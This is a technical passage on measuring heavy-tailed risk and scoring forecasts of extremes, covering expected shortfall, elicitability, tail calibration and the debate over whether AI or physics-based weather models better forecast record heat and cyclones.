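In most other settings the size of the loss does matter, and a quantile ignores it. B's 99% quantile would still be 0.5 if the loss from each failure were a billion. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) make this criticism of value at risk, which is what banks call a quantile of their losses, in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* They also point out that the quantile of a combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. For example, B's 99.9% quantile is 0.5 for one case, but 1,000.5 for the total of two independent cases. B has the lower median loss for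 a single use, but the higher median total after 693 uses, because by then more than half of users have met at least one failure.

An evaluator can capture B's failures by choosing a higher quantile, since B's 99.95% quantile is 1,000, but this requires some idea of how rare the failures are. Quantiles still stay finite, and are often easy to estimate, when the mean is infinite.

### Expected shortfall

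Expected shortfall takes into account the size of the losses beyond the quantile. It is also never higher for a combination than the sum of the figures for its parts, so a bank can add up its departments' figures to get an upper limit for the whole bank. Emmer and colleagues conclude that it is a good measure despite some difficulties with checking it.

Expected shortfall is hard to estimate because the estimate rests on very few observations. Emmer and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that one extra data point can move an estimate of expected shortfall much further than an estimate of a quantile. They reply that large losses in finance and insurance are real events, not measurement errors, and that insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. But accurate records don't solve the shortage of data. In a 500-case test of B, the estimated expected shortfall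 for the worst 1% is either 0.5 or at least 200, while the true value is 100.

Expected shortfall also ignores the other 99% of cases. A system that always lost 99 would score slightly better than B, although its mean loss would be 66 times as high. A sensible compromise is to set a limit on expected shortfall and choose the system with the lowest mean loss among those within that limit. This suits a company deciding how much money to hold in reserve and, as the earlier bound for subpopulations shows, a developer whose next customers may resemble an unknown 1% of past cases.

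### The worst case and the chance of catastrophe

If an attacker can choose the cases and knows how to trigger B's failure, every case may produce a loss of 1,000. The failure rate in ordinary tests is then irrelevant, and the worst case is the right criterion. The worst case is also a reasonable criterion when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the worst loss would be intolerable.

Outside such situations, the worst-case criterion is hard to defend, because it rules out B even if B fails only once in a trillion cases. When losses have no upper limit, the criterion gives every system the same infinite value. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, warn that strict worst-case reasoning lets anyone with a frightening enough story veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. One answer is to apply the criterion only to certain risks.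 The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limit their precautions to systemic risks from heavy-tailed processes in which harm multiplies. But Tetlock and colleagues argue that deciding which stories to take seriously still requires a tacit judgement of probability. The criterion is therefore most useful when engineering or physics, rather than somebody's imagination, determines what can happen.

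The probability of at least one catastrophe avoids this problem and suits events such as bankruptcy, after which further losses make no difference. The evaluator must state the number of uses, because B's chance of at least one failure is 10% in 100 uses and 63% in 1,000.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects that catastrophes have no typical size when harm is heavy-tailed. If losses have a tail index of 1.5, those above 1,000 average 3,000 and those above a million average 3 million. Taleb compares a forecast of "collapse" to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill". An evaluator can answer much of this objection by reporting the probability that losses exceed each of several thresholds. The probabilities for all possible thresholds determine the mean, but a short list always leaves out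 the far tail.

### Judging the estimator

After choosing what to estimate, an evaluator still has to choose how to judge the estimates. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate B's mean loss from 500 cases. They could take the plain average, or they could treat failures as flukes and always answer 0.5. A third, more cautious option is to add the loss from one imaginary failure to the total before dividing by 500.

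| Estimate of B's mean loss | Mean squared error | Typical error | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61% of tests |
| Always 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Plain average with one extra failure | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

The three estimates have the same median error. The one that ignores failures has the smallest squared error but always leads to the wrong choice between A and B. The cautious estimate always leads to the right choice here, even though its squared error is the largest. Caution is not always better, though. If B failed only once in 10,000 cases, its mean would be 0.6, and the cautious estimate would still favour A.

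Squared error and typical error also ranked the plain average and the log-sum-exponential estimator in opposite orders in the earlier comparison. If an underestimate could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system, the frequency and size of underestimates matter more than either criterion.

### Which criteria allow forecasts to be scored

Forecasters may disagree about B's mean or expected shortfall, and one would like later outcomes to show who was closer. A scoring function S(x, y) gives a penalty for the forecast x when the outcome is y. A property of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected penalty at the true value of that property and nowhere else. Squared error, (x − y)², does this for the mean, and absolute error, |x − y|, does it for the median. For the quantile at level p, a suitable function is

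S(x, y) = (1[y ≤ x] − p)·(x − y),

where 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise.

The score has to match the property being forecast. For example, a forecaster who correctly gives B's mean as 1.5 has an expected absolute error of 2.0, while one who answers 0.5 has an expected absolute error of only 1.0.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows the same effect in a simulation of a volatile asset. A statistician who knew the true mean for each day forecast that mean and had an average absolute error of 0.97. A pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day did slightly better, with 0.96. Squared error ranked them correctly, with 5.07 for the statistician and 7.61 for the pessimist. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either name the property they want or announce the scoring function in advance.

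Expected shortfall is not elicitable by itself. Suppose system C loses 100.45 on every case, which equals B's expected shortfall for the worst 1%. If a suitable scoring function existed, 100.45 would have the lowest expected penalty for both systems. It would also have the lowest expected penalty for an equal mixture of their cases, because the mixture's expected penalty is the average of the expected penalties for B and C. But the mixture's expected shortfall is about 145, so no such function exists.

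*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves that expected shortfall is elicitable together with the corresponding quantile. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of scoring functions for the pair. They write outcomes as returns, so a loss of 5 is −5. If v is the forecast quantile, e the forecast average of the worst fraction α, and x the actual return, one of these functions is

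S(v, e, x) = (1[x ≤ v] − α)·(v − x) + exp(e)·(1[x ≤ v]·(v − x)/α + e − v − 1).

The first part rewards a correct quantile, v. For a given v, the expected value of the second part is lowest at e = v − E[max(v − x, 0)]/α, which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes if v is correct. In the current units, B has an e of about −100, so exp(e) is around 10^−44 and the second part has almost no effect. Measuring losses in hundreds would fix this.

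Fissler and colleagues use such scores to compare a bank's own risk model with a standard one. A regulator can accept the bank's model unless it is significantly worse, or accept it only if it is significantly better. When data are scarce, the choice between these rules may decide whether the model is accepted. With 500 cases, for example, there is rarely strong evidence either way about B.

Expectiles are another option. The expectile at level τ is the value u at which τ·E[max(X − u, 0)] equals (1 − τ)·E[max(u − X, 0)]. At τ = 0.99 it is 1 for A and about 91 for B. Expectiles are elicitable by themselves. For τ of at least one half, the expectile of a sum of losses is never more than the sum of their expectiles, a property expected shortfall also has. Emmer and colleagues nevertheless see no sufficient reason to replace expected shortfall with expectiles. If two losses always rise together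 but not in proportion, expectiles can make holding both appear to spread the risk when it does not.

### Why no score can identify a tail

The worst case and the tail index are harder to score than expected shortfall. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that neither is elicitable. Under mild conditions, neither becomes elicitable even when paired with a finite list of well-behaved elicitable properties.

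Asking for a complete probability distribution does not solve the problem. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. That is, if S̄(F, G) is the expected penalty of forecast F when outcomes follow G, then S̄(G, G) ≤ S̄(F, G) for all F and G.

Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. For a small λ, mix them into a forecast M = λF + (1 − λ)G. An expected penalty under M is a weighted average of those under F and G, so

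(1 − λ)·S̄(M, G) = S̄(M, M) − λ·S̄(M, F).

Propriety gives S̄(M, M) ≤ S̄(G, M) and S̄(M, F) ≥ S̄(F, F). Substituting both, and expanding S̄(G, M) in the same way, gives

0 ≤ S̄(M, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)]·(S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)).

The last bracket does not depend on λ, and the proof assumes it is finite. The difference in score therefore approaches zero as λ does. But M has F's heavy tail for every λ above zero, because the heavier part of a mixture eventually dominates. So under any scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution.

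The same inequalities cover the more dangerous mistake. If M is the truth and somebody forecasts G, the expected penalty is at most λ·(S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)) above the minimum. System B is a case of this, with G a certain loss of 0.5, F a certain loss of 1,000 and λ = 0.001. One common proper scoring rule is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a loss of at most z. A perfect forecast of B's losses has an expected CRPS of 0.9985. A forecast that leaves out the failures altogether has 0.9995, and it scores better than the perfect one in the 61% of 500-case tests that contain no failure.

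With enough data, a strictly proper score can separate any two particular forecasts, but the theorem means that no fixed amount of data is enough to detect every wrong tail. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using several scoring rules together does not help. However, Brehmer and Strokorb note that people usually want the tail index only to estimate a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and forecasts of either can be scored against outcomes.

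### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the extreme cases, which matter most, can reward a forecaster who always predicts failure. Suppose one forecaster gives each of B's cases a 0.1% chance of failure and another gives each a 100% chance. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On the cases that failed, the first forecaster averages 0.998 and the second averages a perfect 0. Over all cases, the first averages about 0.001 and the second about 0.999.

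In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) found the same reversal in a less obvious setting. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part μ and random noise. The best possible forecast was μ, and an "extremist" always forecast μ + 2.5.

| Mean squared error | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast, μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
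| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist, μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Anyone who looked only at the largest outcomes would choose the extremist. People often judge forecasters this way in public debate, because few ask about the forecasts for uneventful days. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

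The reversal has a general cause. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is proportional to w(y)·g(y), where g is the true density, rather than equal to g. When only losses above 100 count, this forecast for B is a loss of 1,000 with certainty. Selecting cases by what the forecasters predicted does not create this incentive. The dilemma is also weaker when outcomes are highly predictable. When there was little enough noise, the best forecast scored best even on the largest outcomes.

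### Threshold weights and tail calibration

A better remedy is to attach the weight to thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z)·(F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

With w(z) = 1 for z above some level r and 0 below it, this score measures how well the forecast predicts whether the outcome will exceed each threshold above r. It still counts every case, including those where nothing extreme happened, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. When Lerch and colleagues applied it to the top 5% of the distribution in their simulation, using full probability forecasts, the best forecast scored 0.018, one that ignored μ scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

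The weighted score is still a proper scoring rule, so the theorem about tails applies to it too. It also may not use the data any better than an unweighted score. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues tested how well scores could distinguish a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed Student t distribution. Weighted scores generally did no better than unweighted ones, and in the far tail the ordinary logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome, did much better than the weighted scores. This is probably because comparing two forecasts by the logarithmic score is nearly the same as running a likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when one of the forecasts is true.

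Allen and colleagues check whether each forecast is reliable in the tail instead of ranking the forecasts. For a high threshold t, they divide the number of outcomes above t by the number the forecasts implied, which gives the occurrence ratio. If 10,000 forecasts each give a 0.1% chance of a loss above 100, there should be about ten such losses. Twenty would give a ratio of 2 and suggest that the forecasts understate the chance of large losses.

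They also check how large those losses are. For each outcome y above t, they compute

z = (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)).

The value z is the forecast probability that a loss above t would be no larger than y. If the forecasts describe severity correctly, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many values close to 1 mean that the large losses were larger than forecast. A forecast is tail calibrated if, as t rises, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the values of z approach an even spread.

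Both checks are necessary. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who uses irrelevant information but still gets the overall frequency of large losses right. When a huge loss occurs, the forecaster has usually predicted a calm day, so almost every z is close to 1. Ordinary calibration checks are also not enough, because errors in the tail can cancel errors elsewhere.

Tail calibration does not show that a forecast is informative. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day can pass the checks, so Allen and colleagues suggest repeating them within groups of similar cases. The main obstacle is again too little data. A correct forecast for B implies an expected 0.5 failures in 500 cases, so the occurrence ratio will be either 0 or at least 2, and never close to 1.

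### Accurate probabilities and heavy-tailed payoffs

These scoring problems underlie a long dispute about expert forecasts. A forecaster who predicts that B will lose less than A on the next case is right 99.9% of the time, but a company that acts on this prediction every time will lose about 50% more than if it had chosen A. Taleb argues that psychologists and economists often mistake skill at yes/no questions for skill at handling real gains and losses.

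The mathematical argument compares the expected loss from outcomes above a high threshold K with K times the probability of exceeding K, which treats every such loss as exactly K. For a normal distribution, the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1 as K rises, and it is already down to 1.14 at the threshold that 1% of outcomes exceed. For a power-law tail, the ratio approaches a/(a − 1), which is 3 in the earlier Pareto example and 11 when a = 1.1. In both cases, even a perfect forecast of the probability of exceeding K leaves out most of the expected loss from outcomes above K.

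Taleb adds that the two quantities can move in opposite directions. If a log-normal outcome becomes more uncertain while its mean stays fixed, the chance of exceeding the mean falls towards zero, but the expected payoff from exceeding it rises. A forecaster's track record can also mislead. Brier scores always lie between 0 and 1, so their average settles quickly, even if the forecaster's profits and losses are heavy-tailed and would take far longer to judge.

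In 2022, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used this reasoning against superforecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research programme to find and train people who are good at estimating the probabilities of political events. They called it a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess tail risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have a clear answer, and had never aimed to assess tail risks. Its designers chose events with a probability of roughly 10% to 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts.

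Tetlock and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms for the same number of correct warnings. In an illustration with roughly realistic values, to catch half of all real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of harmless situations and ordinary forecasters in 31%. How many false alarms to accept is a value judgement, and someone who fears ruin can accept many. Accurate forecasts of small events may also give early warning of large ones, as when a minor naval clash makes a major war more likely.

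They also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested where this happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) go further in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, calling forecasting tournaments misaligned with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, were not persuaded. They write the expected loss from outcomes above K as

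K·Pr(X > K) + ∫ Pr(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

A tournament question covers only the first term. With a tail index of 1.5, the second term is twice as large. They add that a modest error in a probability can become a huge error in the size of the loss. For a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the loss that a fraction p of cases exceed is proportional to p^(−1/a). If all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the expected value of that loss is infinite whenever a is 1 or less, as they believe it is for wars and pandemics. They conclude that skill at estimating the probability gives no information about the expected loss.

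That conclusion is too strong. The expected loss above K is the probability of exceeding K multiplied by the average size of such losses, so a better estimate of the probability improves one of the two factors. For B, whose failures each cause a loss of 1,000, the probability is the only unknown. Learning that B fails one time in 4,000 instead of one in 1,000 would reverse the choice based on mean loss. But Tetlock's results are for events with a 10% to 90% chance, so they are weak evidence that anyone could tell those two rates apart.

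Taleb's point becomes more important when the loss from a failure is also uncertain. Suppose each of B's failures causes a loss of at least 1,000, and these losses follow a Pareto distribution. With a tail index of 1.5, the average loss per failure is 3,000, and B has the lower mean loss if it fails less than once in 6,000 cases. With an index of 1.2, the average is 6,000, and B must fail less than once in 12,000 cases. If the index is 1 or less, B's mean loss is infinite at any failure rate above zero, so a better estimate of the failure probability cannot change the ranking.

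## The dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters now have to choose between criteria in practice. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models did worse than a physics-based model on record-breaking temperatures and winds. Later that year, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that newer AI models did better than physics-based models on record heat. The two teams tested different models in different years and disagree about what makes a comparison fair.

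An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next six or twelve hours, and repeats that step to forecast many days ahead. A physics-based model calculates each step from equations that describe the atmosphere. The AI models in this dispute learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF also runs the physics-based models they are compared with.

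### Why records are a useful test

When a temperature is higher than any recorded before at the same place and time of year, the local data contain no similar case to reweight, so a forecast has to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues point out that people prepare for the extremes of recent decades, so events that go far beyond them often cause especially large damage.

Temperature is not heavy-tailed. Statisticians usually model hot extremes with a reversed Weibull distribution, which has a finite maximum. Any heavy tail is more likely to be in the damage that heat causes. Suppose the margins by which temperatures exceed old records follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1°C, and damage doubles with each degree. Damage then has a power-law tail with an index of 1/log 2, or about 1.44, until the temperature nears its maximum. A forecast that is 2°C too low would understate the damage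 by a factor of four.

This is only an illustration, because none of the studies discussed here measures damage. They give equal weight to equal areas of land or to each storm, so a model could score well and still fail on the few events that cause most of the damage.

### A model trained without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately removed strong storms from an AI weather model's training data. They trained the model, FourCastNet, on several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. From one version they deleted every moment at which the air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Low pressure marks a strong storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they deleted the same amount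 of data at random from another version but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each version.

The test consisted of 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, which in ERA5 meant a pressure below 970 hPa. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would then stay above 980 hPa for five days. The other storms showed the same pattern. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in the reduced data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

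Yet the three versions scored similarly on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so an evaluator who looked only at global averages would have missed the failure.

The experiment is better evidence about missing extremes than a comparison between unrelated forecasting systems, because the versions share one design and training method and the control rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. But the gap in the data differed somewhat from a natural one. FourCastNet's training uses two later time steps, so Sun and colleagues also had to delete the two samples before each strong moment. The remaining data therefore included storms close to 988 hPa only if they did not cross that limit within the next 12 hours. Many storms come close to 988 hPa, so the training data gave good evidence that storms stop strengthening there. A natural record would give weaker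 evidence of such a limit, because few storms come close to the maximum.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models did forecast that storms in the missing basin would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although they remained in the reduced data and had equally low pressure. They draw their energy from a different process, and their winds and pressure are related differently. Performance seems to depend on whether the training data include events that develop in a similar way, rather than on whether one variable has reached the same value.

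Even the version trained on all the data failed to reproduce the normal balance between wind and pressure near a storm's centre, yet it forecast the strengthening fairly well. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that adding physics to AI models by enforcing this balance would be enough. They tested only one model and one kind of event, so the result may not apply to heat waves.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

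Zhang and colleagues tested models that other developers had already trained. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and counted every later value above it as a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is much smaller, because one heat wave can break records in many neighbouring cells. Keeping only the largest record in each cell and month did not change the ranking of the models.

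The physics-based model in the comparison was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Over all of 2020, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time from the start of a forecast to the moment it describes), but a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, did not. HRES had smaller errors than all three for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Results for 2018 were similar.

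The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Most of this growth came from forecasts that were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if the models had a soft limit near the old record. HRES showed this tendency much less. The AI models also predicted too few records. To test whether a simple adjustment would fix this, Zhang and colleagues shifted all forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual variability at each place and month. HRES still caught more of the real records than the AI models did at the same share of false alarms among predicted records.

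To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by forecast instead of outcome. They compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast in cases where both predicted a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. The developers had fine-tuned this version of GraphCast on data from 2016–2021, which include the test year. That overlap should have helped GraphCast, which makes the result for HRES more convincing. However, this comparison had far fewer cases and excluded every record that either model failed to predict.

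### An average against a single simulation

GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather are deterministic, so they give one value for each place and time. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, which teaches them to forecast a mean. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues object that the two kinds of forecast estimate different quantities, and that even a perfect forecast of the mean will understate extremes. Google's *Benefits and limitations* describes a similar effect, in which predicting an average loses fine detail as uncertainty grows.

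Suppose that, given today's weather, the temperature three days from now follows a normal distribution with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The record is 39°C, so the chance of breaking it is 6.7%. The table compares a perfect mean forecast with a single random draw from the same distribution.

| | Mean forecast | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, all days | 2.0°C | 2.8°C |
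| Days on which it predicts a record | 0% | 6.7% |
| Root-mean-square error, record days | 4.0°C | 4.4°C |
| Average shortfall, record days | 3.9°C | 3.9°C |

The mean forecast never predicts a record, so anyone who counts predicted records will prefer the random draw. This supports part of the objection. But on the days when a record occurs, the mean still has the smaller error, and both forecasts fall short by the same amount on average. The reason is general. If the draw X has mean μ and variance σ², and is independent of the actual outcome y given today's weather, then

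E[(X − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ².

A single draw has a larger expected squared error than the mean, by σ², whatever the outcome. The difference between forecasting a mean and running a single simulation can therefore explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but not why HRES was more accurate when records occurred. HRES may have been more accurate because it was too warm on hot days in general, because the reference data favoured it, or because the AI forecasts were too low even as estimates of the mean.

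Results from Wessel and colleagues also suggest that HRES did not behave like a random draw. They compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. When a heat record occurred in 2022, HRES's forecast was above the ensemble mean more than 80% of the time, while a random draw would be above it about half the time. Some of this difference may be because the ensemble then ran at about half the resolution of HRES, and because the reference data came from HRES's own starting conditions.

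The cases that Zhang and colleagues selected by forecast are more informative. If two forecasts start from the same data, a forecast of the true mean has the lowest expected squared error in any cases chosen using only the forecasts. GraphCast's larger error therefore suggests a real weakness, though there were few cases. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two studies in which deterministic AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones after an optimal statistical correction. The researchers fitted and evaluated that correction on the same data, so it may not work as well on new forecasts.

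### Comparing ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem of different estimands by comparing ensembles, which are all meant to represent the full range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI systems from Google, WeatherNext Gen (the operational version of the GenCast model) and WeatherNext 2 (based on the FGN model).

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, explain how FGN produces different forecasts from the same starting conditions. At each step, the model receives 32 random numbers that change how its neural network processes the weather. In training, it makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each outcome y, and the developers minimise

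½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

This estimates the CRPS. The first part favours forecasts close to the outcome, and the second favours forecasts that differ from each other. A model that always gave the same central value would therefore score worse than one with the right spread.

Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar trouble with extrapolation, because they learn from the same historical data. Theory also gives reason for concern, since any proper score provides only a weak incentive to get rare extremes right. For heat in 2022, however, both AI systems did better than the physics-based ensemble on the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS at every lead time from 12 hours to five days.

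The next table gives the results for records. A miss is a record above every ensemble member's forecast, and the range covers different lead times. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

| | Members | Missed records | Observed records ÷ number forecast | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 50 | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Same, with statistical correction | 51 | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
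| WeatherNext Gen | 56 | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 64 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The miss rates are hard to interpret, even though they look like decisive evidence for AI. Even a perfect ensemble misses some records. In the example with a mean of 36°C, a perfect ensemble with 50 members would miss 28% of records, and one with 64 members would miss 23%. More importantly, the corrected physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2. The correction fits a normal distribution in each grid cell, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Most of the difference in miss rates therefore comes from errors that a fairly simple adjustment can remove, not from physics-based models being unable to simulate record heat.

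The corrected ensemble avoided misses partly by predicting too many records, about 39% more than occurred. Wessel and colleagues suspect that a normal distribution has too heavy a tail for record temperatures, which fits the usual assumption that temperatures have a finite maximum. The Brier score is a fairer measure of the AI system's advantage than the miss rates because it also penalises false alarms, and on that score WeatherNext 2 was about 12% better than the corrected ensemble. WeatherNext 2 also passed the tail calibration checks, predicting about the right number of records and giving reliable probabilities for how far temperatures would exceed the previous records.

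Twelve hours before a record temperature in London during the July 2022 heat wave, all 50 simulations in the raw ensemble were too cool, but the AI systems gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. In Brussels, the AI systems at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

These results cover one variable in one year. They also describe the physics-based ensemble as it was in 2022, before ECMWF doubled its resolution in June 2023. They do not contradict the finding that older, deterministic AI models did worse than HRES in 2018 and 2020.

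### Disagreement about which records occurred

An evaluator also needs to know which records occurred, and the reference datasets often disagree. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. HRES-fc0 contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Some of these records may not reflect unusual weather. The old maximum always came from ERA5, while the new temperature came from HRES-fc0, which has finer detail in mountains and along coasts. A cell that is always warmer in HRES-fc0 can therefore break an ERA5 record on an ordinary hot day. Zhang and colleagues' test of operational models has the same problem. HRES-fc0 gives 338,235 wind records for 2020, more than six times as many as ERA5.

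Google's developers had fine-tuned both AI systems on HRES-fc0, so the systems could learn its local peculiarities. Their performance was much closer to that of the raw physics-based ensemble when judged against ERA5 instead. They still missed fewer records, but the ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours. An earlier GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly did better than the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when judged against ERA5, but was the worst of the systems when judged against HRES-fc0.

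Weather station measurements provide a more independent check, although both datasets already use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, compared with the raw physics-based ensemble. The AI advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than the HRES-fc0 results suggest. Every system also did worse when checked against stations. About half of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were above every member of the physics-based one. One likely reason is that a forecast for a grid cell about 25 km wide cannot capture conditions at a single station.

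This check will be less independent for newer systems, because Google also trained WeatherNext 3, the successor to WeatherNext 2, on station observations.

### Were the 2022 records in the training data?

If a model's training data included the 2022 records, forecasting them well is not evidence that it can extrapolate. It is unclear whether WeatherNext 2's training data included them. Alet and colleagues used 2022 to check FGN during development, then trained the final model on data through 2022 and tested it on 2023. Google's catalogue describes WeatherNext 2 as an operational version derived from that research model. Its archived forecasts begin in January 2022, but the catalogue does not give the last year of training data behind them. Google's model specifications name the training datasets, also without years. If Google used the same training period as for the final research model,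 WeatherNext 2 was trained on the records in this test.

WeatherNext Gen's 2022 forecasts are a cleaner test because the model had not been trained on data from that year. For each year's forecasts, its developers fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 up to the start of that year. Its results were nearly as good as those of WeatherNext 2, so the AI advantage over the raw physics-based ensemble does not depend on overlap between the training data and the test year.

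Even this does not show that WeatherNext Gen had to go beyond all its training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records by the maximum for 1979–2017, but the model's training data also covered 2018–2021. In a stable climate with independent years, about 91% of 2022 values above the 1979–2017 maximum would also exceed every value from 2018–2021. Warming lowers that share because it also makes high temperatures more likely in 2018–2021.

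A local record can also be an ordinary temperature in another place or season. The records include winter days and nights, and a January record may be a normal spring temperature at the same location. The ocean-basin experiment suggests that a model can sometimes use similar events from other regions. A stricter test would include only heat waves with no close counterpart anywhere in the training data.

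### Cyclone paths and peak winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones. They scored forecasts of 41 storms in 2025 by how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's actual position. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the storms, and the operational GenCast did better than it for 78%. On average, FGN's probability density at the actual position was about 2.5 times that of the physics-based ensemble.

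This is strong evidence that FGN forecasts the paths of most storms better, but not that it can extrapolate. Sun and colleagues note that large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and such winds are common in the training data. Their version of FourCastNet, trained without strong storms, still forecast paths well. A count of wins also doesn't measure the size of each error or the damage each storm did, so a model that won on 37 of 41 storms could still be worse on the four most damaging ones.

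The scores have two other limits. They include only ensemble members in which the tracking software found the right storm, 79% of members for FGN and 66% for the physics-based ensemble. Chalumeau and colleagues also selected storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so their test does not count false alarms about storms that never formed.

FGN predicted storm strength less well than storm paths. Both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. FGN still scored better on average over the area around each storm because it put the strong winds in the right places. Its better path forecasts may help in deciding whom to evacuate, but judging whether a building or flood barrier will hold requires an accurate forecast of the peak.

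FGN and GenCast may have produced weak winds because they learned an error from ERA5 that fine-tuning did not fully remove. This would be a simpler explanation than failed extrapolation. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and both models produced winds closer to ERA5 than to the fine-tuning data. Both largely reproduced the normal relationship between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

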